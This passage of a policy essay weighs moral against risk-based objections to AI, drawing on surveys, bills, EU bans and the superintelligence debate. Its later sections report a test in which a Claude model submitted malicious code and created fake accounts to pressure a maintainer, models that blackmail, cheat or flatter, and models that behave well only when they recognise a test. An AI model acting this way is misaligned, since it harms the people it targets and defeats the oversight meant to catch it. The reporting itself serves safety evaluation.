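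Few couples need germline editing for now. As Jerabek and colleagues acknowledge, most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Testing fails for some couples because too few of their embryos are healthy, and a few couples can't produce a healthy embryo at all. These couples would make the strongest case for lifting the ban, but there may be too few of them to support a company. A larger market would have to come from parents who want to lower their children's risk of common conditions such as heart disease, or to improve their children in other ways, and the public finds these uses hardest to accept.

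A ban in one country also has limits, because patients can go abroad. Three-person IVF is still illegal in the United States, yet clinics in countries with little regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to a November 2026 article listed alongside *At meeting on guardrails for gene editing of human embryos*. Some clinics promote it for infertility in general, without evidence that it helps. If germline editing spreads in the same way, the first large group of edited children may be born where nobody is collecting the data needed to judge its safety.

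## Moral objections to AI that do not depend on risk

Few people have ever wanted a cloned or edited child, but more than a billion people already use AI. Evidence could in principle weaken much of the opposition to AI, because it concerns harms such as lost jobs or systems that escape human control. Other objections would remain even if AI worked perfectly and hurt nobody, and researchers have begun to measure how many people hold them.

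### Authenticity, dignity, judgment and consent

Some things seem to lose their value if no person made or meant them. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports discussions with a group of participants about four imagined AI systems for spiritual life. Their main worry was that bringing such an opaque technology into their relationship with God would make the experience less authentic. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, found similar worries when they asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they give to AI. One academic would take the key points for a lecture from a chatbot but not the whole lecture, because it "wouldn't be my contribution", an objection that would still apply if the chatbot were better.

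A second objection is based on human dignity. Someone might think a child is owed the attention of a person who cares about her, even if a machine would keep her just as safe and happy. As with cloning, this is a moral objection only if the person would still hold it after learning that the child was thriving.

People also think that some decisions belong to humans, such as whether to kill an enemy or send someone to prison. According to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), earlier research found people reluctant to let AI make moral decisions. Some doubt that AI can reason about morality as well as a person, and better AI might change their minds. But people also want to question whoever made a decision and hold someone responsible for it, and making AI more accurate would not meet that demand.

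The last objection concerns creators' consent. Companies trained models on the work of artists and writers, often without asking them. If that was wrong, the wrong happened before anyone used the models, so evidence about the models' safety is irrelevant. But permission or payment could end the objection, so a restriction based on it could have a clear condition for being lifted that is unrelated to risk.

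### A minority that says it will not move

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* is the most direct attempt to find out whether people oppose AI the way many oppose modified food. Its authors include the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Yoel Inbar, and Inbar also worked on the surveys of modified food.

The researchers first analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about modified food and vaccines, and this language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. This is evidence about how journalists write, and their readers may not feel the same way.

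The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 percent opposed each use, and most of these opponents said their view would stay the same whatever the benefits and risks. Most also thought that a little of the practice was as bad as a lot and that it was wrong for everyone, which are two other marks of a sacred value.

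Either finding is misleading without the other. Even if every opponent would object regardless of the consequences, at most 44 percent of Americans would have an absolute objection to the most opposed of these uses, and at most 6 percent to the least opposed. For genetically modified food, about 45 percent of Americans had an absolute objection in Scott and colleagues' 2013 survey, and 53 percent did in a later survey by Inbar and colleagues. In an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, her doctoral supervisor Michael Inzlicht stresses that the people who moralize AI are a minority, though a loud one.

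The number of true absolutists may be even smaller, since many people who gave absolute answers about genetically modified food had misunderstood the question or could not imagine the food being safe. The number also depends on how AI is used. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits when considering AI for art, companionship or legal work, but apparently not when considering chatbots.

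People who moralized AI art also tended to moralize AI companions and legal tools. Their answers were so closely correlated that a single *latent factor*, an unmeasured trait that statisticians infer from correlations, described them better than separate factors for each use. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a general moral feeling about AI. They also found that people who moralized AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the moral intuition comes first and the reasons later.

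That may be true, but other traits could produce the same pattern. Someone who distrusts technology companies might oppose all of these uses because they expect each to do harm. That person would also give practical reasons, but these would be their actual reasons for objecting.

### How much risk and benefit leave unexplained

Researchers can also look for objections that don't depend on risk by testing how well risk and benefit predict people's judgments, and then what else improves the prediction. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 589 Americans and 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each participant saw 12 of them, ticked whether they considered each one risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Letting AI decide whether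 to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant had the highest, 6.01.

The researchers then tried to predict the average rating of each use from the share of people who had ticked each quality.

| Qualities in the model | Variation in average acceptability explained |
|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | 69.6% |
| Risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability | 91.4% |

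Risk and benefit leave about 30 percent of the variation unexplained, and the other three qualities account for nearly three quarters of that. They may matter more than this suggests, because people also tended to see little benefit in the uses they called unnatural (the correlation was −0.62), and this calculation attributes the whole overlap to benefit. For workplace and government uses, the model's average acceptability rating is 2.62 points lower when everyone calls a use unnatural than when no one does. The same difference for risk is 1.64 points.

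But the three extra qualities, reduced accountability, dishonesty and unnaturalness, are not purely moral. People also tended to see uses that reduced accountability as risky, perhaps because mistakes are harder to correct when nobody is responsible for them. Dishonesty usually harms the person deceived. Unnaturalness is the objection most likely to be unrelated to harm, and people ticked it most often for a romantic relationship with an AI robot.

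The figure of 91.4 percent also describes only average ratings, which hide disagreement between people. Differences between the 100 uses accounted for only 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings, so even a perfect prediction of the averages would leave most of that variation unexplained.

The same people ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, and someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6 percent of the variation. The two groups mostly agreed about which uses were risky or dishonest but agreed much less about which were beneficial, so better evidence of benefit might settle some of that dispute.

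### Jobs that people would keep for humans

Unlike the researchers on these two projects, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked people to suppose that AI had become better at a task. In their survey, summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 American adults rated a total of 940 occupations. Each person rated ten of them twice, first judging whether AI should take over the job's main tasks given what it can do now, then imagining AI that outperformed human workers at a much lower cost.

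Friis and Riley distinguish resistance to AI based on performance, which fades as AI improves, from resistance based on principle, which does not. In their study, a majority supported automation in 30 percent of occupations with current AI and in 58 percent with better AI. They conclude that most resistance is based on performance.

Replacing workers with AI initially lacked majority support in 70 percent of occupations, and the promise of better and cheaper AI won a majority in only about 40 percent of those. Support may have risen in the rest without reaching half. But *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that people were still ambivalent about or opposed to replacing nuclear reactor operators and bakers.

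The researchers measured principled objections with seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if its average score was clearly above 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. About 12 percent of occupations met this standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

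| Occupation | Repugnance of automating it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Athletes are the most revealing case because a robot that runs faster than any human endangers nobody. People watch races to see what humans can do, so replacing the runners with robots would remove the reason to watch. The high score for judges fits the belief that people should make certain decisions, and the scores for childcare workers and therapists fit the objection from dignity.

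The remaining occupations, roughly 30 percent, were not classed as repugnant to automate but still lacked majority support in the second scenario. Some respondents may not have believed that AI could do those jobs better. Others may have worried about the workers, since the scenario specified good performance and low cost but not what would happen to the people replaced. An objection about unemployment depends on consequences, even though better AI would strengthen it.

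Respondents' moral objections also seem to be more about AI replacing workers than about AI itself, since about 94 percent favored using current AI to help workers. The survey asked people only to imagine automation, and Riley warns that they may become less comfortable with it once it happens.

### Machines that decide to kill

A moral objection to AI is easiest to state for autonomous weapons: a machine should never decide to kill a person. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how far that objection extends by surveying 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Participants rated six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

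The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country. People who agreed, for example, that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable were less likely to support it, but this belief was not broadly associated with their views on the six uses taken together. The strongest predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views about military force.

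The principle that machines must not decide to kill is narrow, but that does not make it weak. Someone who holds it can consistently let AI suggest targets to a human commander. This may not be a real safeguard, since a commander who has only seconds to approve each target may in effect be letting the machine decide.

People who thought AI was dangerous were slightly more inclined to support its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The researchers suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity, perhaps because other countries will have it. If so, a frightening finding about AI could increase support for some of its uses.

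The survey didn't ask whether objectors would change their minds if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of such attitudes depends on how much moral conviction people have, and on whether they object to the weapons' inherent characteristics or to their results. Experiments in the United States suggest that support varies with the circumstances. But *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that many of those experiments described terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval.

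A newer trial should test these objections more directly. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan to have about 1,500 Americans compare human decisions with AI decisions, either in war or in court. The AI's performance advantage starts at 1 percent and rises to 100 percent for participants who keep refusing it. Anyone who refuses every improvement in performance, fairness and cost counts as a "never-switcher". Half of the participants consider AI that acts alone and half consider AI under human oversight, so the researchers can see whether oversight removes the objection. The registry lists the trial as in development and gives no results.

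### Whether objectors act on their objections

Chan and Kurtis also plan to test whether people will pay for their principles. Participants can change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against AI in weapons or courts. They earn a 75-cent bonus if they leave the donation alone and nothing if they double it. However, the researchers will carry out only one randomly chosen participant's decision. With 1,500 participants, doubling the donation costs each an expected 0.05 cents, so the task cannot show much about how they would behave if their principles were expensive to follow.

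The last study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* provides the best evidence on behavior. The researchers went back to people from their earlier surveys, 75 days later for one group and 573 days later for another, and gave them a grading task in which using AI was to their advantage. People whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less.

Because of the delay, participants could not have adjusted their earlier answers to justify what they did in the task. Something else could still explain both their answers and their behavior. People who find AI confusing, for example, may be more likely to condemn it and less likely to use it. The result also concerns the strength of people's moral feeling, not their answer to the question about prohibition. Many people who moralize AI still use it to some extent.

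Most people never objected to the common uses of AI, so the fact that a billion people use it does not show that the objectors are wrong. Even heavy users can object to particular uses, as when someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every day thinks it would be wrong to marry one.

Religion shows how hard it is to infer behavior from survey averages. Clergy had the highest repugnance score on the published list, yet *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) describes millions of people consulting chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even gods, with some users confessing moral failings. The Vatican has warned against such uses, and Catholic.com dropped the title "priest" from its AI within two days of introducing it because of public criticism. The people confessing to chatbots may be a minority who never shared the objection, or they may share it and use the chatbots anyway. To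 find out, researchers would have to survey people about the objection and track whether those same people use the chatbots.

Social pressure may also make what people say about AI differ from what they do. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies in three countries, with 1,219 participants, in which people who used AI for a task were judged to have lower moral character. It attributes this effect to the impression that they had made less effort. Someone who expects that judgment has a reason to condemn AI in public and use it in private, or to give it up without personally objecting to it.

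Using AI may weaken these objections, as familiarity seems to have done with IVF. In the survey of 100 uses, people who had experience of a use nearly always found it more acceptable than people who didn't. They also saw more benefit in it and considered it less risky, dishonest and unnatural. In the published version of their paper, Eriksson and colleagues say that experience changes attitudes. But they surveyed each person only once, and people who already approve of a use are more likely to try it.

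### Superintelligence is missing from the surveys

The surveys mostly concern AI that does familiar human work. None of them measured how many people think it would be wrong in itself to build *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Study | What people judged | Closest it comes to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* | Art, chatbots, companions, legal tools and other uses | None of these four uses |
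| Eriksson and colleagues | 100 ways to use or treat AI | AI that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons |
| Friis and Riley | Replacing workers in 940 occupations | AI that outperforms humans at one job |
| Jungherr and colleagues | Six military uses | A question about existential threats, used to measure general views of AI |

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, come closer by studying whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral or less dangerous. But those expectations are about how the machine would behave, and someone could expect a superintelligence to be kind and still think that nobody has the right to create it.

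Existing results suggest different guesses about what people would say. If people have one general moral feeling about AI, those who condemn AI art would probably condemn superintelligence too, as would many others who find it more disturbing than AI art. The military survey gives a reason to doubt this, because a firm principle about one use of AI had little effect on views of the other uses.

Researchers could ask people whether a company should be allowed to build a superintelligence that had been proved safe. Many respondents would probably refuse to believe that it was safe. If they said no, their answers would look like a moral prohibition even if fear of disaster were their only reason.

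## What current and proposed AI restrictions rest on

Companies, legislators and campaigners have written many restrictions on AI, so one can apply the lifting-condition test to their wording. Most texts on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, concern harms that somebody could look for. The EU's list of banned uses is closer to a moral prohibition, and the best-known call to ban superintelligence combines risk-based and moral grounds.

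### Developers' own thresholds

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model will need if it has them. Each company tests its new models, and a model that reaches the threshold for one of these abilities needs better security or tighter limits on use. These restrictions are risk-based, though the frameworks mostly set conditions for tightening them rather than loosening them.

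In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had in effect taken on the burden of proving that a model lacked this ability, so it applied the safeguards without having established that Claude Opus 4 had it.

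A developer can also loosen its safety framework without new evidence that its models are safe. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI could argue that, although its own model was no safer, its original requirements no longer prevented much harm.

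Companies write, interpret and revise these frameworks themselves. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### Three bills in Congress

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

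| Bill | Who tests the models | When a company can release one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organizations | Unless the government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | After it gets approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it meets federal safety standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it |

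The sponsors cite risk as their reason. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that developers could lose control of "rogue collusive AI agents", though he also expected great benefits from the technology. Jacobs wants emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

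The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, sets unusually clear conditions for lifting a suspension. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to end it once the company met them or the danger passed. It would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

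An order like this can't stay in force just because nobody lifts it, as the current US ban on dangerous pathogen research can. But if the evidence is unclear, the model stays in use. US chemical law worked roughly this way after 1976, while the MONITOR Act is closer to the rules for new drugs.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, considering the probability and size of both.

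This is nearly the rule B > P × L and has the same weakness. Outside verifiers would have to estimate very small chances of enormous losses, and no record of past use could help them much.

The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials could raise that threshold, which would exempt more models, but they could not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model might one day fall below the threshold.

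Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the July bill let companies decide whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it, even though they have a strong incentive to release. It credited the bill with letting the government halt a release afterward. The revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, though it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

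The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

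A limit on the rate of growth is still risk-based, but no test of a single model could show that it was no longer needed. Regulators would need evidence about how fast they can detect and fix problems. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, by which time the tests they rely on may be out of date.

The government has already restricted models without these laws. According to LawAI, a legal research organization, it used export controls on June 12, 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, over concerns about the model's hacking abilities. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw public access. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI showed officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and, at their request, first released them to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Hashim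 and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize this approach. A law could at least require officials to publish what a company must demonstrate.

### Europe's prohibited practices

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI. Its preamble justifies the bans on the grounds that these practices "contradict Union values of respect for human dignity", among other values. The European Commission has to consider each year whether to amend the list of banned practices, but the law doesn't specify any finding that would lead to a practice being removed.

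Even so, the list is less purely moral than the preamble suggests. The ban on manipulative AI applies only where the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", so a system shown to be harmless would fall outside it. The ban on reading employees' or pupils' emotions has an exception for medical and safety reasons. Part of the preamble's case for this ban is that the science behind such systems is doubtful, an objection that better science could answer. But the preamble also cites their intrusiveness and the unequal power between employers and workers, and a more accurate system might make those objections stronger.

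The EU has since added a clearer example of a moral prohibition. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into naked ones. There is plenty of evidence that victims often suffer badly, but most supporters would presumably still want the ban if a victim never found out about the picture. No study of the apps' effects would change their minds, because they object to using somebody's body without consent.

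The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Legislators delayed these risk-based rules because companies had complained about the burden and the technical standards they needed were late. Those reasons had little to do with risk, and nobody had shown that the systems were safe. The amendment also extended a set of moral rules.

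### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement that tens of thousands of people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives its text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both

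- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

In 2023 the institute asked for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the new statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause. But the ban is conditional, so it isn't a moral prohibition in the strict sense. Someone who thought creating a superintelligence was wrong in itself could not consistently agree to lift the ban once everyone else was satisfied.

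The condition about scientific consensus is risk-based but hard to meet. Scientists would have to agree about a machine nobody had built, using evidence from weaker ones. Some may insist, as the President's Council did on cloning, that no amount of such evidence is enough. The statement doesn't define "broad", so a determined minority might be able to keep the ban in place. Scientists who discussed embryo editing in 2015 also asked for a consensus, and within two years an influential expert body had moved on without one.

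Public consent is a different kind of condition because it depends on who has the right to decide. Evidence about safety may persuade some people, but they could still refuse because they expect to lose their jobs, distrust the companies, or find the project offensive, and they would not have to give a reason. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organizers' own polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

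The words "not lifted before" also make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a signatory could accept that both had been met and still want to keep the ban. Politicians have started to take up the idea, although the conditions are not settled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence among several AI proposals that senators did not expect to move soon.

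### Keeping humans in control

Many leaders now say that people must stay in control of AI. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that people must "always" stay in control. China used the same word in its account of a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump that month. Two of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues.

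Burnham's reason for the restriction was that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, which is a prediction of danger, although "always" suggests that nothing could lift the restriction. One could test which kind of restriction someone wants by asking what should happen if an AI had governed a city for twenty years better than any mayor. Someone worried only about danger might let it continue, while someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves, even badly, would want an election.

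The principle of human control may be popular partly because people who want to restrict AI for its risks and people who want to restrict it on moral grounds can both support it. The two groups would disagree if AI turned out to be trustworthy, but they don't have to settle that question yet. They could also disagree about what counts as control, for example whether a commander who has only seconds to approve each target is exercising it.

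### Machines that kill

People debating autonomous weapons have had to say whether their objections rest on risk or on morality. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". In 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, argued that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people because it is not mortal and has no morality. On this view, the victim is wronged because nobody considered whether that person should die.

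Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed a target. It doesn't panic or want revenge, and it could report war crimes that soldiers cover up. Arkin points to a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

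Arkin has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can follow the laws of war at least as well as people. This is a risk-based restriction with a stated condition for lifting it. Researchers could use simulations and exercises to gather some of the evidence that the weapons meet that condition. But real enemies would try to fool the weapons, and civilians in a war cannot agree to take part in a trial. Even if the weapons behaved well in exercises, governments might start wars more easily with them because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk.

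If the evidence showed that an attack that would kill ten civilians under human command would kill five under a machine's, opponents who object only to the danger should change their minds. Those who agree with Heyns would have to say that the principle is worth five lives, and some would accept that tragic trade-off. They might also reply that comparing single attacks is misleading because governments will use machines far more often once machines may decide to kill, but that reply, like the objection about danger, is a prediction.

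In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended new rules on autonomous weapons for both risk-based and moral reasons. It proposed banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, a problem that better engineering could remove for a particular weapon. It also proposed, on ethical grounds, banning those that target people. A system that shoots down missiles could remain legal under restrictions because it targets objects.

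On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted five years and a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text only requires weapons to be predictable and accurate, governments could later deploy those that test well. Good test results would not be enough if the text requires a person to make each decision to kill.

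### Whether claims of AI catastrophe can be tested

The strictest proposals depend on predicting an event that has never been observed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods would give a superintelligent AI preferences unlike ours, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that this argument is closer to theology than science. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

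Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that predicts only the final disaster "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk is little evidence of what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in cookies. The cookies could be poisoned, but there is no reason to think so without specific evidence.

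Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to have children but also gave them tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues also object to this comparison. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. Training is therefore more like a child's learning, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

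The most important disagreement is about whether engineers can learn by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares think they get one try, because any method for making AI safe must work the first time an AI is able to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs are powerful but beatable, much as Microsoft is hard to control but can't take over the world. During that time, people could find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

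Defenders of the book reply that it made predictions that could have failed, and that these differed from the predictions of people who thought general AI was impossible this century or would never act on its own. If someone expects the same machines but a good outcome, they say, neither view can be tested against the other until the outcomes differ. Critics answer that a theory compatible with almost anything happening before then still deserves less trust than one whose predictions could more easily fail. Defenders also say that after years of fixing weak models, there will still be a first occasion on which a failure would be fatal. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Barnett and colleagues' insistence that only empirical evidence counts.

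The two sides have at least said how they read certain observations.

| Observation | Barnett and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are helpful in millions of conversations | Evidence against hidden hostile aims | Little evidence, because of how developers train them |
| Some models blackmail people, cheat or flatter users | Rare and humanlike faults | Signs of alien drives |
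| Models behave strangely when users try to trick them | Says little about ordinary conditions | Suggests how a smarter AI might act in new conditions |
| Newer models are easier to control | Fixing problems step by step works | Doesn't show that the fixes will hold once AI can win |

The predicted catastrophe would come only after AI crosses a threshold, so good behavior before then is little evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares's independent reason for expecting such a threshold is largely a comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues are right to challenge that comparison, and the objection about genomes is strong. It weakens the case for near-certain disaster more than the case for worry, because a claim that is hard to test may still be true.

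The "human drives" theory is also rather hard to disprove. People have blackmailed, cheated, lied and murdered, so almost any bad behavior by an AI would look human to someone expecting human drives. The theory would be easier to test if its proponents said in advance what an alien motive would look like.

Some observations should change minds on both sides. If safeguards that worked on one generation of models kept working on much stronger ones, a sharp threshold would look less likely. If they failed abruptly, or if models behaved well only when there were signs of monitoring, confidence in gradual repair should fall. None of this would produce a precise probability of human extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a contrast with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, based on London's death records, that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check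 Graunt's sums, but no such records exist for human extinction.

### Reassuring and worrying results

The best reassuring evidence so far won't stay valid for long. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training.

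A company can't assume that the same will be true of its next model. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so the finding is weak evidence of safety. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

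Other evidence has raised concern. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

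The researchers then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked, including whether it thought the target was part of the exercise. Telling it that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved or may only have recognized the test.

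The incident is a reason not to rely on a model's statements about its values. It also shows that researchers can safely test some of the behavior people fear, long before a model is capable of lasting damage. But it doesn't settle the dispute about catastrophe. Human hackers also do things they know to be wrong, as Barnett and colleagues might point out, and the institute found the fault before anyone was hurt.

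### Who should produce the evidence

If the evidence is this incomplete, it matters who has to supply more of it. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers should base rules on the best available evidence and write rules that produce more of it. They favor testing before release, monitoring for harm after release, more openness about companies' safety practices, and protection for outside researchers.

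Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that calls for evidence-based policy can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s asked governments to wait for better evidence. A high standard of proof favors action on risks that are easy to measure, and companies hold much of the information about their own models. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

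The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want laws that make companies disclose what they know. They differ mainly in emphasis, with one more worried about badly aimed rules and the other about rules that come too late. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, fits both programs fairly well because it makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation of the law to affect AI policy elsewhere.

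Disclosure leaves the burden of proof with the government, however. A stricter approach is to require a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments an AI developer could make:

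- the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe
- safeguards would stop it even if it tried
- it could cause a catastrophe but would not try
- trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe

METR's review mostly supports the argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to carry out dangerous tasks. This argument is also the easiest to test, because evaluators can give the model such a task in a controlled setting and see whether it fails. The test works only if the model is really trying. It is much harder to support the argument that a capable model would not attempt these tasks, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

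Companies may prefer to leave the burden of proof on those who want to stop a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Requiring a safety case would instead put the burden on the developer, who could not release a model without a convincing argument that it was safe. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as convincing, and if they demanded certainty, the requirement would amount to a ban.

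## Whether advocates of AI restrictions should argue from risk or from moral boundaries

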